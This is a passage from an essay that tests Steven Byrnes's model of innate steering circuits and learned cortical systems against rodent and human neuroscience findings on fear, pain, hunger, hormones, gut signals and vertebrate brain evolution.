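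The vLGN may store very little information. When Mederos and colleagues infused it with a drug that activates endocannabinoid receptors, mice stopped fleeing from looming shadows for a long time without any training. A drug that spreads through the tissue can't carry detailed information about shadows, so one uniform change seems to be enough to stop the fleeing. This supports the idea that the vLGN holds a mutable variable, something like a setting for how much a looming shape should frighten the mouse. The experiment doesn't prove that natural learning makes an equally uniform change.

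Researchers could test this by teaching a mouse that one kind of looming shape is harmless and another comes before a shock. If the mouse fled only from the dangerous shape, and still did so with its cortex, hippocampus and amygdala silenced, the vLGN or another region below them would be storing more than one setting. If the mouse could learn the same distinction for arbitrary pairs of patterns, that would be strong evidence against Claim 2.

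Conway, Autore and colleagues (2025), in *Extinction and subsequent updating of innate fear responses to a visual looming stimulus...*, found that mice lost the same reaction through repetition alone. After repeated rounds of 15 looming shadows over six days, the mice no longer froze or sheltered when they saw the shadow. The deep superior colliculus and the periaqueductal grey also responded less, as we would expect if the vLGN now inhibited the colliculus more strongly.

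The researchers then paired the shadow with a foot shock. A day later the mice froze at it again, but the responses in the two midbrain regions did not recover. The restored fear depended on a group of cells in the ventral hippocampus that the original, innate fear had not needed. This fits well with Byrnes's model, in which a learned fear uses the Learning Subsystem and an innate one can do without it. The innate reaction still mattered. When the researchers gave other mice the same training with a dimming disc, which mice don't naturally fear, those mice did not become afraid of it.

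### Pain that fades when relief is expected

Suppressing an escape changes only what an animal does, but pain is also a supervisory signal. A cortex that can reduce pain can therefore alter the signals that are supposed to train it.

The brainstem has its own system for suppressing pain. According to *The Perception and Endogenous Modulation of Pain*, activating the periaqueductal grey produces strong pain relief in animals. This region acts through the upper medulla, which sends fibres to the spinal cord, where signals from injured tissue enter. When a placebo, a treatment with no active ingredient, reduces pain, a learned expectation seems to start the process.

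Chong Chen, Grégory Scherrer and colleagues (2024) trained mice to expect pain relief when they walked from a painfully hot chamber to a second chamber. When the researchers later made both floors equally hot, the mice still preferred the second chamber and took longer to show signs of pain there. Neurons running from the rostral anterior cingulate cortex, at the front of the brain's midline, to the pontine nuclei in the brainstem became more active as the mice expected relief. Silencing this pathway disrupted the effect, and activating it relieved pain in untrained mice.

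The pontine nuclei carry signals from the cortex to the cerebellum and previously had no established role in pain. Many of their neurons have opioid receptors. Purkinje cells in the cerebellum showed activity similar to that of the cingulate neurons, but the experiments did not show how the cerebellum then reduces pain. Much of the known route thus consists of regions that Byrnes calls learners, with a brainstem relay between them.

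A separate experiment in rats with nerve pain found that placebo pain relief involves a pathway from the medial prefrontal cortex to the periaqueductal grey. *Opioidergic activation of the descending pain inhibitory system underlies placebo analgesia* (2025) reports that prefrontal cells with opioid receptors normally inhibit the neurons that form this pathway. The brain's own opioids silence these cells, so the prefrontal neurons can activate the brainstem's pain control. Suppressing the pathway weakened the placebo effect.

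In people, evidence that the body's own opioids contribute to placebo pain relief goes back to 1978. *Placebo Effects in Neurological Diseases* recounts how Jon Levine and colleagues found that naloxone, a drug that blocks opioid receptors, also blocked placebo relief in patients recovering from dental surgery. Later studies with a radioactive tracer that attaches to opioid receptors also pointed to the release of natural opioids. But opioids don't explain every case. Fabrizio Benedetti and colleagues (2011) first gave volunteers ketorolac, a painkiller that doesn't act on opioid receptors, and found that the placebo relief that followed depended on cannabinoid receptors.

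*Bridging the Translational Divide in Pain Research* describes an experiment in which volunteers received weaker electric shocks whenever they wore an inert cream. The cream later reduced their pain from stronger shocks. This kind of training reduces pain more than a verbal promise of relief does. Expectations can also increase pain. *Forebrain to Midbrain Cholecystokinin Inputs Mediate Nocebo Hyperalgesia from Contextual Sources* (Poulson, Skvortsova and colleagues, 2026) traces one such effect in mice to a pathway from the forebrain to the midbrain.

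Byrnes can explain much of this. The genome supplies the opioid system, and a learned prediction of relief turns it on, much as a prediction of food turns on salivation. In the mouse experiment, the drop in heat taught the animals what to expect, so an innate signal trained the expectation that later reduced their pain.

Someone who expects relief and therefore feels less pain gets apparent confirmation of that expectation. Marieke Jepma and colleagues (2018) found that expectations about pain can reinforce themselves in this way. The Learning Subsystem can therefore bias the signal that is supposed to correct it. The bias is limited, since an inert cream doesn't make surgery painless. But it still complicates Claim 3, which treats the Steering Subsystem as the source of motivation, because the strength of an innate punishment depends partly on what the person has learned.

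### Fear that comes back

In fear extinction, a rat freezes less and less at a tone that no longer comes before a shock, but the original association survives. As Conway and colleagues note, extinguished fear usually returns after about three weeks, and extinction learning tends to apply only in the place where it happened. An unexpected shock can also bring the fear back.

In 2000 Gregory Quirk and colleagues found that rats with damage to the lower medial prefrontal cortex stopped freezing at a tone during extinction training but froze at it again the next day. Mohammed Milad and Quirk (2002) then recorded neurons in the infralimbic cortex, part of this region, and found that they responded to the tone only when the rats were recalling extinction. Stimulating the infralimbic cortex while the tone played reduced freezing in rats that had never had extinction training.

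The infralimbic cortex is thought to act partly through the intercalated cells, small clusters of inhibitory neurons between the basolateral and central amygdala. These cells can inhibit the central amygdala, which triggers freezing. Ekaterina Likhtik and colleagues (2008) destroyed many of these cells in rats after extinction. The rats' fear returned, and those with fewer surviving cells froze more.

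The prefrontal cortex may be needed mainly to store the new learning. Fabricio Do Monte and colleagues (2015) silenced infralimbic neurons during extinction training, and the rats remembered the extinction poorly the next day. Silencing the neurons during the later test had no effect. The higher visual areas seem to have a similar role when mice learn to ignore a shadow.

Extinction is weaker evidence against one-way steering than it looks. The cortex, the basolateral amygdala and the central amygdala all fall within Byrnes's Learning Subsystem, so extinction is mostly one learned response restraining another. The brainstem can still produce freezing. Teaching signals from the brainstem also seem to contribute to extinction. Ximena Salinas-Hernández and colleagues (2018) found that some midbrain dopamine neurons become active when an expected shock does not arrive, and that silencing them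 at that moment impairs extinction.

The suppression of innate fear was more durable than ordinary extinction of learned fear. Conway's mice still responded weakly to the shadow three weeks later and in an unfamiliar place. This may be because the vLGN change acts directly on the escape circuit, whereas extinction depends on the animal recognising where it is. An innate reaction can therefore be easier to suppress lastingly than a learned one.

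### Hungry animals that don't eat

Learned fear can also suppress an innate drive. Reppucci (2015), in *The functional forebrain circuitry of fear-cue inhibited feeding in food-deprived rats*, studied rats that had learned a tone came before an aversive event. When they later heard the tone, the rats ate less even though they had been deprived of food. The effect occurred in both sexes, and earlier experiments had produced it with a place instead of a tone.

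The earlier work had also shown that rats need the central amygdala, but not the basolateral amygdala, for this response. To find how the amygdala might reach the feeding circuits, Reppucci injected one tracer into the medial prefrontal cortex and another into the lateral hypothalamus. Both travelled backwards along nerve fibres to the neurons that project to those regions. Nearly all the labelled amygdala neurons contained only one tracer, so the amygdala can influence the lateral hypothalamus directly and, through different neurons, by way of the prefrontal cortex. These maps show possible routes, but not which one stops a rat from eating.

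Byrnes can explain why a frightened rat refuses food, because avoiding a shock is also an innate drive. The tone links the rat's situation to that drive, and fear outweighs hunger. Recordings from the AgRP neurons could show whether the rat's hunger has faded or has only been outweighed. If the neurons stayed active while the rat ignored its food, the hunger signal would still be present.

People refuse food for reasons that seem much less like an innate drive. In 1981, ten Irish republican prisoners starved to death after 46 to 73 days on hunger strike. In the Minnesota Starvation Experiment of 1944–45, 36 conscientious objectors lived on about half their usual food for six months to help doctors learn how to treat famine victims. They lost about a quarter of their body weight and became preoccupied with food. A few broke the diet, but most kept to it even though they stayed hungry.

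Dieters face a similar problem for longer. Priya Sumithran and colleagues (2011) put 50 overweight people on a ten-week diet and measured an average loss of 13.5 kilograms. A year later, the participants still reported more hunger than before the diet, and their appetite hormones had not returned to their earlier levels. If an innate system keeps producing hunger, it can eventually override a decision to eat less, which the dieter has to renew at every meal.

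The cortex also has more control over some reactions than others, and the genome seems to determine how much. People can refuse food until they die, but nobody can die by holding their breath, because breathing restarts when they lose consciousness, if not before.

### Whose wish is it to resist?

Jeff Hawkins explains such struggles as a contest between noble aims in the neocortex and base drives in the older parts of the brain. In *A Thousand Brains* he describes "us" as trapped in a body largely controlled by "an ignorant brute, the old brain". This fits how self-control feels, since a person on a hunger strike is likely to see the hunger as an intrusion and the cause they are striking for as their own.

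The cortex's abilities also lend some support to the idea that it can overrule innate reactions. Its world model can represent the consequences of a meal or a war decades ahead, which no hypothalamic circuit can do. Todd Hare and colleagues (2009) scanned dieters as they chose between foods. In those who resisted tempting but unhealthy food, activity in a prefrontal region that tracks how much someone wants an item also reflected how healthy the item was, and another prefrontal region seemed to influence that activity.

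Byrnes replies that people can use foresight to predict what will happen, but not to determine which outcome to want. In *Two subsystems*, he imagines telling someone that they ought to put pebbles in their ears. The listener asks why, and no answer will persuade them unless it eventually appeals to something they already care about. Byrnes thinks that ethical arguments ultimately appeal to social instincts such as sympathy and a sense of fairness. He cites high-functioning sociopaths, who can answer questions about honour and justice correctly but aren't motivated by honour or justice.

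On this account, a hunger striker has at least two innate drives in conflict. One makes food attractive, and another, probably social, has become attached through learning to the idea of freedom. Byrnes also tries to explain why the conflict feels unequal. He argues that any plan to control oneself involves thinking about oneself, which people strongly associate with how they would look to others. These thoughts evoke pride or shame, so planning mostly supports social drives rather than hunger.

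Byrnes's reply succeeds if, as Hawkins writes, the neocortex has no goals or values of its own. But Hawkins could instead say that the cortex acquires values from innate drives, and that these values then persist independently of the drives. The psychologist Gordon Allport proposed something similar in 1937 and called it "functional autonomy". One of his examples was a former sailor who first went to sea to earn a living and still longs to be there, though his longing may no longer depend on the needs that led to it.

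Byrnes's own model leaves room for this, because the Steering Subsystem sometimes uses the Thought Assessors' evaluation of a thought unchanged. When a reader asked whether the information that guides thinking then comes entirely from the learned part, Byrnes answered "basically yes", within the limits of his model. An innate circuit may have trained that evaluation years earlier. But at that moment, "motivation comes from the Steering Subsystem" describes how a wish arose and the route its signals take, not what determines whether the person acts on it.

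### What could refute Claim 3?

Scans of the prefrontal cortex during self-control can't settle the dispute, since both accounts predict activity there. Heroic acts of self-denial can't settle it either, because Byrnes can always propose an innate drive behind them, such as a desire for freedom, whose circuit nobody has identified. Used this way, Claim 3 would be compatible with any behaviour.

To avoid this, Byrnes would have to name the drive before the experiment. Researchers could then test his proposal in rats, which will learn to open a container to free a trapped cagemate even when they could have chocolate instead (Ben-Ami Bartal et al., 2011). Suppose that, from birth onwards, they silenced the hypothalamic and brainstem circuits that Byrnes considers necessary for sociability. If the rats still went without food to free a companion, and had nothing else to gain, the proposed source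 would be wrong. If the same happened with every plausible innate source, Claim 3 would be false for that motive.

To test functional autonomy, researchers would instead let the rats develop the habit of helping as usual, and silence the innate circuits only in adulthood. If helping faded over the following weeks, the motive would still need support from the Steering Subsystem. If it persisted, and the rats kept finding new ways to free their companions when the old ones failed, the learned part would be sustaining the goal by itself. Byrnes could still say that the motive came "ultimately" from an innate drive, but Allport would be right that it no longer depended on that drive.

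## How much of motivation comes from outside the brain?

Both parts of Byrnes's model are in the brain. But hunger depends on hormones from fat and the stomach, infection suppresses the desire to eat or move, and signals from the intestine can make an animal prefer one drink to another. These influences reach the brain through the blood and nerves, especially the vagus nerve, which connects the organs of the chest and abdomen to the brainstem. They matter most for Claim 3, because a motive that starts in the gut or the ovaries doesn't obviously come from the hypothalamus and brainstem.

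### Hormones that signal fat and fasting

Fat cells release leptin in proportion to the body's fat stores, and the stomach releases ghrelin when it is empty. Leptin inhibits the AgRP neurons, the hunger cells of the hypothalamus, and ghrelin excites them. According to Cassidy and Tong's *Hunger and Satiety Gauge Reward Sensitivity* (2017), hungry mice also respond more strongly than fed ones to amphetamine and cocaine, while leptin makes animals seek these drugs less. AgRP neurons also send fibres to the VTA that reduce dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens. Cassidy and Tong suggest that this suppression lifts when the neurons fall silent at the sight of food, which makes the animal more willing to work for the food.

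Some hormonal effects outlast the hormone, such as ghrelin's effect on the inputs to AgRP neurons. *Hunger states switch a flip-flop memory circuit* (Yang, Atasoy and colleagues, 2011) proposed that ghrelin starts a chemical loop in the nerve endings, which then sustains itself until leptin resets it. The synapses therefore have two stable states, like the electronic flip-flop that stores one bit in a computer.

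Leptin also affects the number of synapses. Mice overeat and become obese if they can't make the hormone. Shirly Pinto and colleagues (2004) found that these mice have an abnormal balance of excitatory and inhibitory synapses on AgRP neurons and on neighbouring cells that suppress appetite. An injection of leptin moved the balance towards normal within six hours, before the mice began to eat less.

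Leptin has a more permanent effect in newborns. The fibres that connect AgRP neurons to the rest of the hypothalamus grow in the first weeks after birth, and Sebastien Bouret and colleagues (2004) showed that they grow poorly in mice without leptin. Giving newborns the hormone restored the growth, but giving it to adults did not. A newborn's leptin depends partly on its mother's diet. Shigeo Yura and colleagues (2005) found that when pregnant mice ate too little, the normal surge of leptin in their pups came early, and the pups later gained more weight on a fatty diet. Mice with the same genes can thus grow different hunger circuits without learning anything.

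### How pregnancy makes a mouse parental

Most wild female mice that have never mated kill pups, and laboratory virgins often neglect them. In *Hormone-mediated neural remodeling orchestrates parenting onset during pregnancy*, Ammari, Monaca and colleagues (2023) found that the change to caring for pups begins before a female gives birth. They gave females access to pups before, during and after pregnancy. On day 18 of pregnancy, shortly before birth, every female carried the pups to her nest, taking 40 seconds on average, compared with 478 seconds for virgins.

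Practice doesn't explain the difference. Females with their ovaries removed met pups just as often but did not improve in the same way, and females that first met pups on day 18 were already parental.

The hormones act on the medial preoptic area, at the front of the hypothalamus, where about a fifth of the neurons release the peptide galanin. When Ammari and colleagues deleted the receptor for either oestradiol or progesterone from these neurons alone, pregnancy no longer made the mice parental. They still cared poorly for pups after giving birth, so neither the hormones released at birth nor the first days of motherhood made up for the loss.

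Recordings from brain slices showed that the two hormones have separate effects. Oestradiol made the galanin neurons less active at rest but easier to excite. Progesterone made them grow more dendritic spines, the tiny bumps where many synapses form, and receive more excitatory input. The effects of oestradiol were gone by a month after birth, but the additional synapses remained. In living mice, the neurons also became more selective for pups over other animals and objects, and this change lasted too.

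The hormones trigger the same lasting new synapses in the hypothalamus of every pregnant female, and the change always affects responses to pups. It therefore resembles puberty more than learning, which makes it weaker evidence against Claim 2 than it might seem. Experience could still play a role. The mice in the imaging experiment had met pups as virgins, which could have contributed to the sharper responses, and Ammari and colleagues don't know where the new inputs come from.

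Virgins that live with a mother and her litter also come to care for pups. According to *Neural circuits for mammalian parental behaviour*, the hormones of motherhood engage the same circuits and make caregiving a stable state. Males that have never mated attack pups, but they start caring for pups around the time their own are due, according to *Neural basis for behavioral plasticity during the parental life-stage transition in mice* (Miyamichi, 2024). Mating or living with a pregnant female presumably starts the change. If these experiences add the same synapses to the galanin neurons, the hypothalamus stores an effect of an animal's social life. That effect would still be a mutable variable if all the experiences led to one fixed parental state. If a male came to care only for pups that smelled of a particular mate, and the galanin neurons stored that smell, that would be learning.

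### Why sick animals stop eating

An infected mouse eats, drinks and moves much less than usual. This seems to help it survive, since force-feeding infected animals increases deaths. Ilanges, Shiao and colleagues (2022), in *Brainstem ADCYAP1+ neurons control multiple aspects of sickness behaviour*, imitated infection by injecting mice with lipopolysaccharide (LPS), a component of the outer membrane of some bacteria. Over the next day, mice given a moderate dose ate 0.39 grams of food, while mice given salt water ate 4.06 grams.

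LPS also reduced eating in hungry mice, and by nearly the same amount whether they were starved, lacked leptin, or were having their AgRP neurons stimulated. A bodily signal can therefore override even a strong innate drive.

LPS activated many cells in two neighbouring parts of the medulla, the nucleus of the solitary tract and the area postrema. *The ins and outs of the caudal nucleus of the solitary tract* (Holt, 2022) describes the first as a major first stop for signals from the vagus nerve. The area postrema samples the blood. Ilanges and colleagues gave the activated cells an artificial receptor for a particular drug and let the mice recover for three weeks. When the drug switched the cells back on, the healthy mice ate 0.05 grams in 12 hours, compared with 3.10 grams for controls. They also drank almost nothing, hardly moved and became colder.

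Inhibiting the same cells during a new dose of LPS raised food intake from 0.15 to 1.60 grams, about half of what the healthy controls had eaten, but did not prevent the change in temperature. The cells therefore produce much, but not all, of the sickness behaviour. These experiments can't distinguish a mouse that has lost its appetite from one that feels too ill to eat.

The vagus nerve carries much of the information the brain receives about an infection. In *A body–brain circuit that regulates body inflammatory responses*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2024) found that cutting the nerve below the diaphragm removed about 80% of the brainstem's response to LPS. Immune cells detect the LPS and release cytokines, signalling proteins that either promote or calm inflammation, and the nerve responds to these rather than to LPS itself. Of 423 vagal neurons observed, 21 responded to inflammatory cytokines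 and 11 others to a calming one.

The hypothalamus also takes part. *Caudal DMN neurons innervate the spleen and release CART peptide* describes the classical pathway, in which the vagus signals the hypothalamus, triggering a chain of hormones that ends in cortisol, which reduces the inflammation. Research on rats also links neurons in the arcuate nucleus, the part of the hypothalamus that contains the AgRP cells, to the sickness behaviour that follows an injection of the cytokine interleukin-1, according to *Brain Perivascular Macrophages Do Not Mediate Interleukin-1-Induced Sickness Behavior in Rats*.

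Jin and colleagues showed that the brainstem both responds to inflammation and restrains it. When they silenced the cells that LPS activates, blood levels of one inflammatory cytokine rose from about 200 to 800 picograms per millilitre, and levels of an anti-inflammatory cytokine fell from about 750 to 250. Stimulating the cells had the opposite effect, but only in mice that had received LPS. The immune system and the brainstem therefore form a feedback loop. As far as these experiments show, the brainstem's rule in this loop is innate, as Claim 2 predicts.

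### Sugar without taste

The brain gets information about food first from the mouth and later from the gut. Tan, Sisti and colleagues (2020), in *The Gut-Brain Axis Mediates Sugar Preference*, separated the two sources by offering mice bottles of glucose solution and artificial sweetener at equally attractive strengths. At first the mice drank from both at similar rates, but after 48 hours they drank almost entirely from the glucose bottle. Mice without working sweet-taste receptors made the same switch, so something other than sweetness must have taught them which bottle to choose.

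The gut seems to sense glucose through SGLT-1, a protein that carries it into intestinal cells. Blocking SGLT-1 greatly reduced vagal neurons' response to glucose in the intestine. These neurons excite cells in the nucleus of the solitary tract, in the brainstem. In six mice, Tan and colleagues silenced the brainstem cells that sugar activates. The mice still preferred sweet drinks to water, so their innate liking for sweetness was intact. But they never came to prefer sugar to sweetener, because they had lost the ability to learn from what sugar does in the gut.

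The researchers could also create a preference by activating this pathway when a mouse consumed something it had not previously preferred. The gut therefore provides a supervisory signal that can make almost any drink attractive. Yamada, Natsubori and colleagues (2025), in *Immediate glucose signaling transmitted via the vagus nerve in gut–brain neural communication*, traced the signal's effects through the vagus nerve and dopamine to the frontal cortex. *Gut–brain circuits for fat preference* reports that fat in the intestine also drives a preference through the gut–brain route.

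Researchers disagree about what the gut detects. Tan and colleagues found that mice also developed a strong preference for a form of glucose the body can't use as fuel. But in *Sugar Metabolism Regulates Flavor Preferences and Portal Glucose Sensing*, mice strongly favoured flavours paired with ordinary glucose over flavours paired with the unusable form, and only ordinary glucose raised dopamine when it entered the vein that leads from the gut to the liver. There may be two signals, one for the presence of sugar and another for its use as fuel, and either could be an innate reward.

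### Learning from a meal that made you ill

Food poisoning is harder to learn from, because the illness can begin several hours after the taste has gone. Animals can still learn to avoid a food after one such experience. The learning rule in Byrnes's cake example can't explain this by itself, because it adjusts only connections that are active when the correction arrives.

In *A neural mechanism for learning from delayed postingestive feedback* (2025), Zimmerman, Bolkan and colleagues gave mice sweetened grape Kool-Aid and, thirty minutes later, injected them with lithium chloride, which upsets the gut. Two days later, mice for which the drink had been new avoided it, while mice that had already drunk it safely on four days still preferred it to water.

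The illness signal reaches the amygdala from a group of neurons in the parabrachial nucleus of the brainstem. Stimulating these neurons half an hour after the drink, without any lithium, was enough to create the aversion. *Ingestion-activated CGRP neurons control learning but not satiety* found that silencing the same neurons did not change how much mice ate, although mice needed them to learn about tastes. The neurons therefore act almost purely as a teaching signal.

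To see how the signal becomes linked to the right flavour, Zimmerman and colleagues recorded individual neurons in the central amygdala. The new drink activated 34% of them and water activated 11%. Nearly all the cells became quiet when the mice stopped drinking, so their activity did not continue until the illness. When the researchers stimulated the brainstem neurons half an hour later, the cells that had responded to the flavour became active again, while those that had responded to water mostly did not. When the mice next tasted the flavour, the cells most affected by the stimulation responded to it more strongly.

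This mechanism supports Claim 4. The brainstem signal doesn't need a fixed target for grape Kool-Aid, because it reactivates whichever cells the recent flavour activated. But the experiments don't show what keeps those cells ready to respond, or whether the same process works after several hours. Inhibiting the fibres from the brainstem to the central amygdala weakened the learning but didn't abolish it, so other pathways must contribute.

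An innate bias determines which cues an animal learns about. In 1966 John Garcia and Robert Koelling let rats drink flavoured water while lights flashed and a clicker sounded. Rats that then became ill later avoided the flavour, and rats that received shocks avoided the lights and clicks. Claim 1 allows Byrnes to attribute this bias to the learner's innate wiring, because a readiness to connect flavours with illness is useless until the animal becomes ill.

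### Gut microbes and the drive to run

Some of the signals come from other organisms, such as gut bacteria. *A microbiome-dependent gut-brain pathway regulates motivation for exercise* (Dohnalová, Lundgren et al., 2022) measured how far 199 genetically varied mice ran on wheels and treadmills. Genetic differences explained less than a fifth of the variation on the treadmill. In genetically identical mice, antibiotics that killed most gut bacteria halved running in both tests, although the animals moved about their cages normally. Their running recovered when the antibiotics stopped. Giving either of two bacterial species to mice raised without any bacteria brought their treadmill running to a normal level.

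In the proposed pathway, bacteria promote the production of fatty molecules in the gut. These molecules excite sensory neurons that lead to the spinal cord, and dopamine in the striatum then rises during exercise. The pathway doesn't use the vagus nerve. Antibiotics nearly eliminated the rise in dopamine. According to NIDDK, the US institute for diabetes and digestive diseases, activating dopamine signalling restored the mice's motivation even without gut bacteria.

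The link between bacteria and dopamine is the weakest part of the evidence. *The Impact of Nutrition, Physical Activity, Beneficial Microbes, and Fecal Microbiota Transplant* objects that the researchers tested sensory neurons in a dish and didn't prove that the two bacterial species send molecules that affect the striatum. Another rodent study, *Fermentation capacity of the gut microbiota influences exercise motivation and neuroendocrine integration*, attributes the drive to exercise to different chemicals, the short-chain fatty acids that bacteria make from fibre. Nobody has shown that either pathway affects how much people want to exercise.

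### What GLP-1 drugs do to appetite and craving

GLP-1 is a hormone that the intestine releases after a meal, and some neurons in the nucleus of the solitary tract make it too. Semaglutide and tirzepatide, drugs for diabetes and obesity, mimic it for days. They can reach receptors in the area postrema and parts of the hypothalamus, where the blood-brain barrier is leaky.

Corby Martin and colleagues (2025) gave 114 adults with obesity or excess weight either tirzepatide, a placebo or an older GLP-1 drug. After three weeks, people on tirzepatide ate about 500 fewer calories than the placebo group at a lunch where they could eat as much as they liked. They also reported less hunger and fewer food cravings.

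The drugs may also affect the desire for alcohol. Christian Hendershot and colleagues (2025) gave semaglutide or a placebo to 48 adults with alcohol use disorder for nine weeks. Those on semaglutide craved alcohol less and drank less on the days they drank, but they did not drink on fewer days. The trial was small, and Mette Klausen and colleagues (2022) had earlier found that another GLP-1 drug, exenatide, did not reduce heavy drinking overall in a trial of 127 patients.

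If the effect on alcohol is real, it supports Claim 3. The drug makes a learned source of pleasure less attractive without teaching anyone anything new about alcohol, as adjusting the Steering Subsystem should. But nausea and a fuller stomach could also put people off drinking, and nobody has shown that the effect in people begins in the hypothalamus or brainstem.

### Inputs, or changes to the rules?

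Suppose that R(event, state) is the reward that innate circuits give to an event when the body is in a given state. All these influences can be understood as changing only the state. A fall in leptin then makes R return a larger reward for food, but R itself is still the function the genome built. This reading leaves Byrnes's model intact, because it treats the gut and the immune system as sense organs, like the tongue.

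On the other reading, some influences replace R with a different rule. A defender of a fixed R can always avoid this conclusion by adding the change to the state, for instance by recording whether the mouse has ever been pregnant. But this defense has no content if the state must include the animal's entire history. It is therefore more useful to ask how long a change outlasts its cause and how much the circuit has to store.

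Infection and GLP-1 drugs look like inputs because their effects fade. Mice recover within about three days from a moderate dose of LPS, a bacterial molecule used to mimic infection. John Wilding and colleagues (2022) found that within a year of stopping semaglutide, people regained two-thirds of the weight they had lost. But leptin in newborns and progesterone in pregnancy change the wiring for months or for life, so it is more natural to say they change the rule. Even so, each has a fixed trigger and, on present evidence, changes the circuit in a way the genome specifies.

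Claim 2 therefore still holds, but it is easy to read too much into it. Steering circuits can change during life, and their settings can't be worked out from the animal's genome alone. The strength of a mouse's hunger can depend on its mother's diet, and its urge to run can depend on bacteria with their own genomes.

For Claim 3, it matters where a bodily signal acquires its value. Glucose in the gut is attractive because of how the brainstem processes the vagal signal, since activating the same pathway artificially works just as well. Byrnes can therefore reasonably count the vagal neurons as inputs to the Steering Subsystem. Hormones are harder to treat this way because they can also reach the Learning Subsystem directly. Catherine Woolley and colleagues (1990) found that the number of dendritic spines in a rat's hippocampus rises and falls with its reproductive cycle. In mothers, changes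 in grey matter volume across the brain track hormone levels.

A hormone that only made the hippocampus learn faster would be a setting of the learning algorithm, like the thyroid hormone that starts the period when imprinting can occur. A hormone that made an animal want something new by acting on the nucleus accumbens would be more than a setting. Researchers could test for such an effect by deleting the receptors for pregnancy hormones from the accumbens of female mice, but not from the hypothalamus or brainstem. If the mice still recognised pups and could fetch them, but no longer worked to reach them, part of the parental motive would depend on a signal that goes from the ovaries to the Learning Subsystem without passing through the Steering Subsystem.

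## Is the same division found in other animals?

Byrnes thinks the earliest vertebrates, about half a billion years ago, already had a simple learning system, steered by a brainstem and hypothalamus. If he is right, living vertebrates should show the same division, because they all descend from those animals. He also sees it in insects. His claim is partly about evolutionary history, and an earlier theory that divided the brain by its evolutionary history turned out to be wrong.

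### Why the triune brain failed

That theory was MacLean's triune brain. In a passage reproduced in *The Brain Is Adaptive Not Triune*, MacLean described three formations that reflect our relationship to reptiles, early mammals and recent mammals. He compared them to "three interconnected biological computers", each with its own intelligence and memory. In his account, the brainstem and basal ganglia handled movement and basic life functions, the limbic system (including the amygdala, hippocampus and hypothalamus) produced emotion, and the neocortex reasoned.

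The earliest vertebrates already had precursors of the basal ganglia, limbic system and neocortex, long before reptiles or mammals existed, so evolution did not add these parts in sequence. In 2022 David Hain and colleagues compared the neurons of a lizard, the bearded dragon, with those of a mouse. They found both conserved and newly evolved types within the same broad classes of neuron, so a mammal's brain can't simply be sorted into ancient areas and new ones.

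Byrnes accepts this in *Two subsystems*. In his account, both subsystems existed from the start and grew more elaborate together. MacLean grouped the striatum with the brainstem, whereas Byrnes groups it with the cortex, which develops from the same part of the embryo. MacLean also treated his three parts as separate minds, while Byrnes's Learning Subsystem has no desires except those that the Steering Subsystem trains into it.

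Byrnes's model therefore avoids the errors that discredited the triune brain. Like MacLean, though, Byrnes infers a tissue's function from its origin. MacLean relied on the tissue's supposed age, while Byrnes relies on its embryonic origin, which seems to have misled him about the cortical amygdala. His four claims also don't depend on his evolutionary account. Even if the cortex had first appeared in mammals, it could still learn from scratch.

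### Finding the same region in two species

Biologists call two structures homologous if they descend from the same structure in a common ancestor. A human arm and a bird's wing are homologous, although they look and work differently. *Refocusing neuroscience* explains that researchers look for homologous brain regions in embryos, which resemble one another across species more than adults do. The embryonic brain of every vertebrate consists of a similar series of segments.

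The telencephalon grows at the front of this series. Different genes are active in its upper part, the pallium, and its lower part, the subpallium. The pallium produces most of its own excitatory neurons, while most of its inhibitory neurons migrate in from the subpallium. Many researchers divide the pallium further into four sectors.

| Embryonic sector | What it becomes in mammals | What it becomes in birds |
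|---|---|---|
| Medial pallium | Hippocampus | Hippocampal region |
| Dorsal pallium | Neocortex | Hyperpallium |
| Lateral pallium | Claustrum and insular cortex | Mesopallium |
| Ventral pallium | Piriform cortex and part of the amygdala | Nidopallium and arcopallium |
| Subpallium | Striatum and pallidum | Striatum and pallidum |

Researchers still dispute some of these boundaries, especially in birds. Most of a bird's pallium is organized in clusters of cells rather than layers, and for much of the twentieth century anatomists mistook it for an enlarged striatum. An international group corrected the names of these regions in 2004.

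### Lampreys and salamanders

Lampreys are jawless fish whose ancestors separated from ours roughly half a billion years ago. Shreyas Suryanarayana and colleagues (2017) found three layers in the lamprey pallium. The pallium receives signals from the thalamus and sends fibres to the midbrain and brainstem, as the mammalian cortex does. In 2020 the same laboratory reported an orderly map of the visual field there. Marcus Stephenson-Jones and colleagues (2011) had found that the lamprey's basal ganglia have much the same parts and connections as a mammal's.

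These findings suggest that the loop between pallium and striatum evolved before jaws did. This fits Byrnes's history well, but the researchers traced connections and recorded responses. They did not test whether the lamprey's pallium learns, or whether it is useless until it has learned.

The cerebellum, a major part of the Learning Subsystem, seems to have evolved after the division already existed. Lamanna, Hervas-Sotomayor and colleagues (2023), in *A lamprey neural cell type atlas*, concluded that the ancestral vertebrate brain probably had no cerebellar cell types. Byrnes's model can allow this, since he says both subsystems expanded.

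Evidence from salamanders complicates the answer. Jamie Woych and colleagues found that the dorsal pallium of a newt lacks the characteristic cells of the neocortex. Its neurons look more like those of the entorhinal cortex and subiculum, which border the hippocampus in mammals. Yin, Li and colleagues (2022) summarise this study in *High-resolution single-cell analysis paves the cellular path for brain regeneration in salamanders*, along with two others on the salamander telencephalon that appeared in *Science* the same year.

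The lamprey pallium has layers, as the mammalian cortex does. If both inherited this organization from a common ancestor, amphibians must have lost much of it. Otherwise, lampreys and mammals evolved similar layers independently.

### Did birds and mammals evolve the same circuit twice?

Mammals, birds and reptiles last shared an ancestor about 320 million years ago. In all three groups, sensory signals pass through a similar chain of neurons in the pallium. Input neurons receive these signals from the thalamus and excite integrating neurons, which excite output neurons that send signals out of the pallium.

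Martin Stacho and colleagues (2020) examined brain wiring in pigeons and barn owls. They used polarised light to map the direction of nerve fibres in thin slices of brain, and injected tracers to follow individual connections. In the sensory areas, fibres ran in two directions at right angles, much like the layers and columns of the mammalian cortex. The same local circuit repeated across each area.

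The resemblance could have been inherited from a common ancestor, or it could have evolved separately because the design works well. Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues tried to settle this in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes* (2025) by comparing how the circuits form. They injected embryos with a chemical that marks cells born at the time of the injection, and later checked where the marked neurons were.

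In the mouse cortex, input neurons are not among the first born, and the last-born neurons are integrators. In the chick's nidopallium, input neurons are born first, and the last-born neurons do not join the circuit. In the chick's hyperpallium, which grows from the same sector as the mammalian neocortex, a neuron's time of birth did not predict its role.

Geckos showed both patterns. Their dorsal cortex developed roughly as the mouse cortex does, with output neurons first, while a structure corresponding to the bird's nidopallium formed input neurons first. This result comes from only eight embryos, too few for statistical tests.

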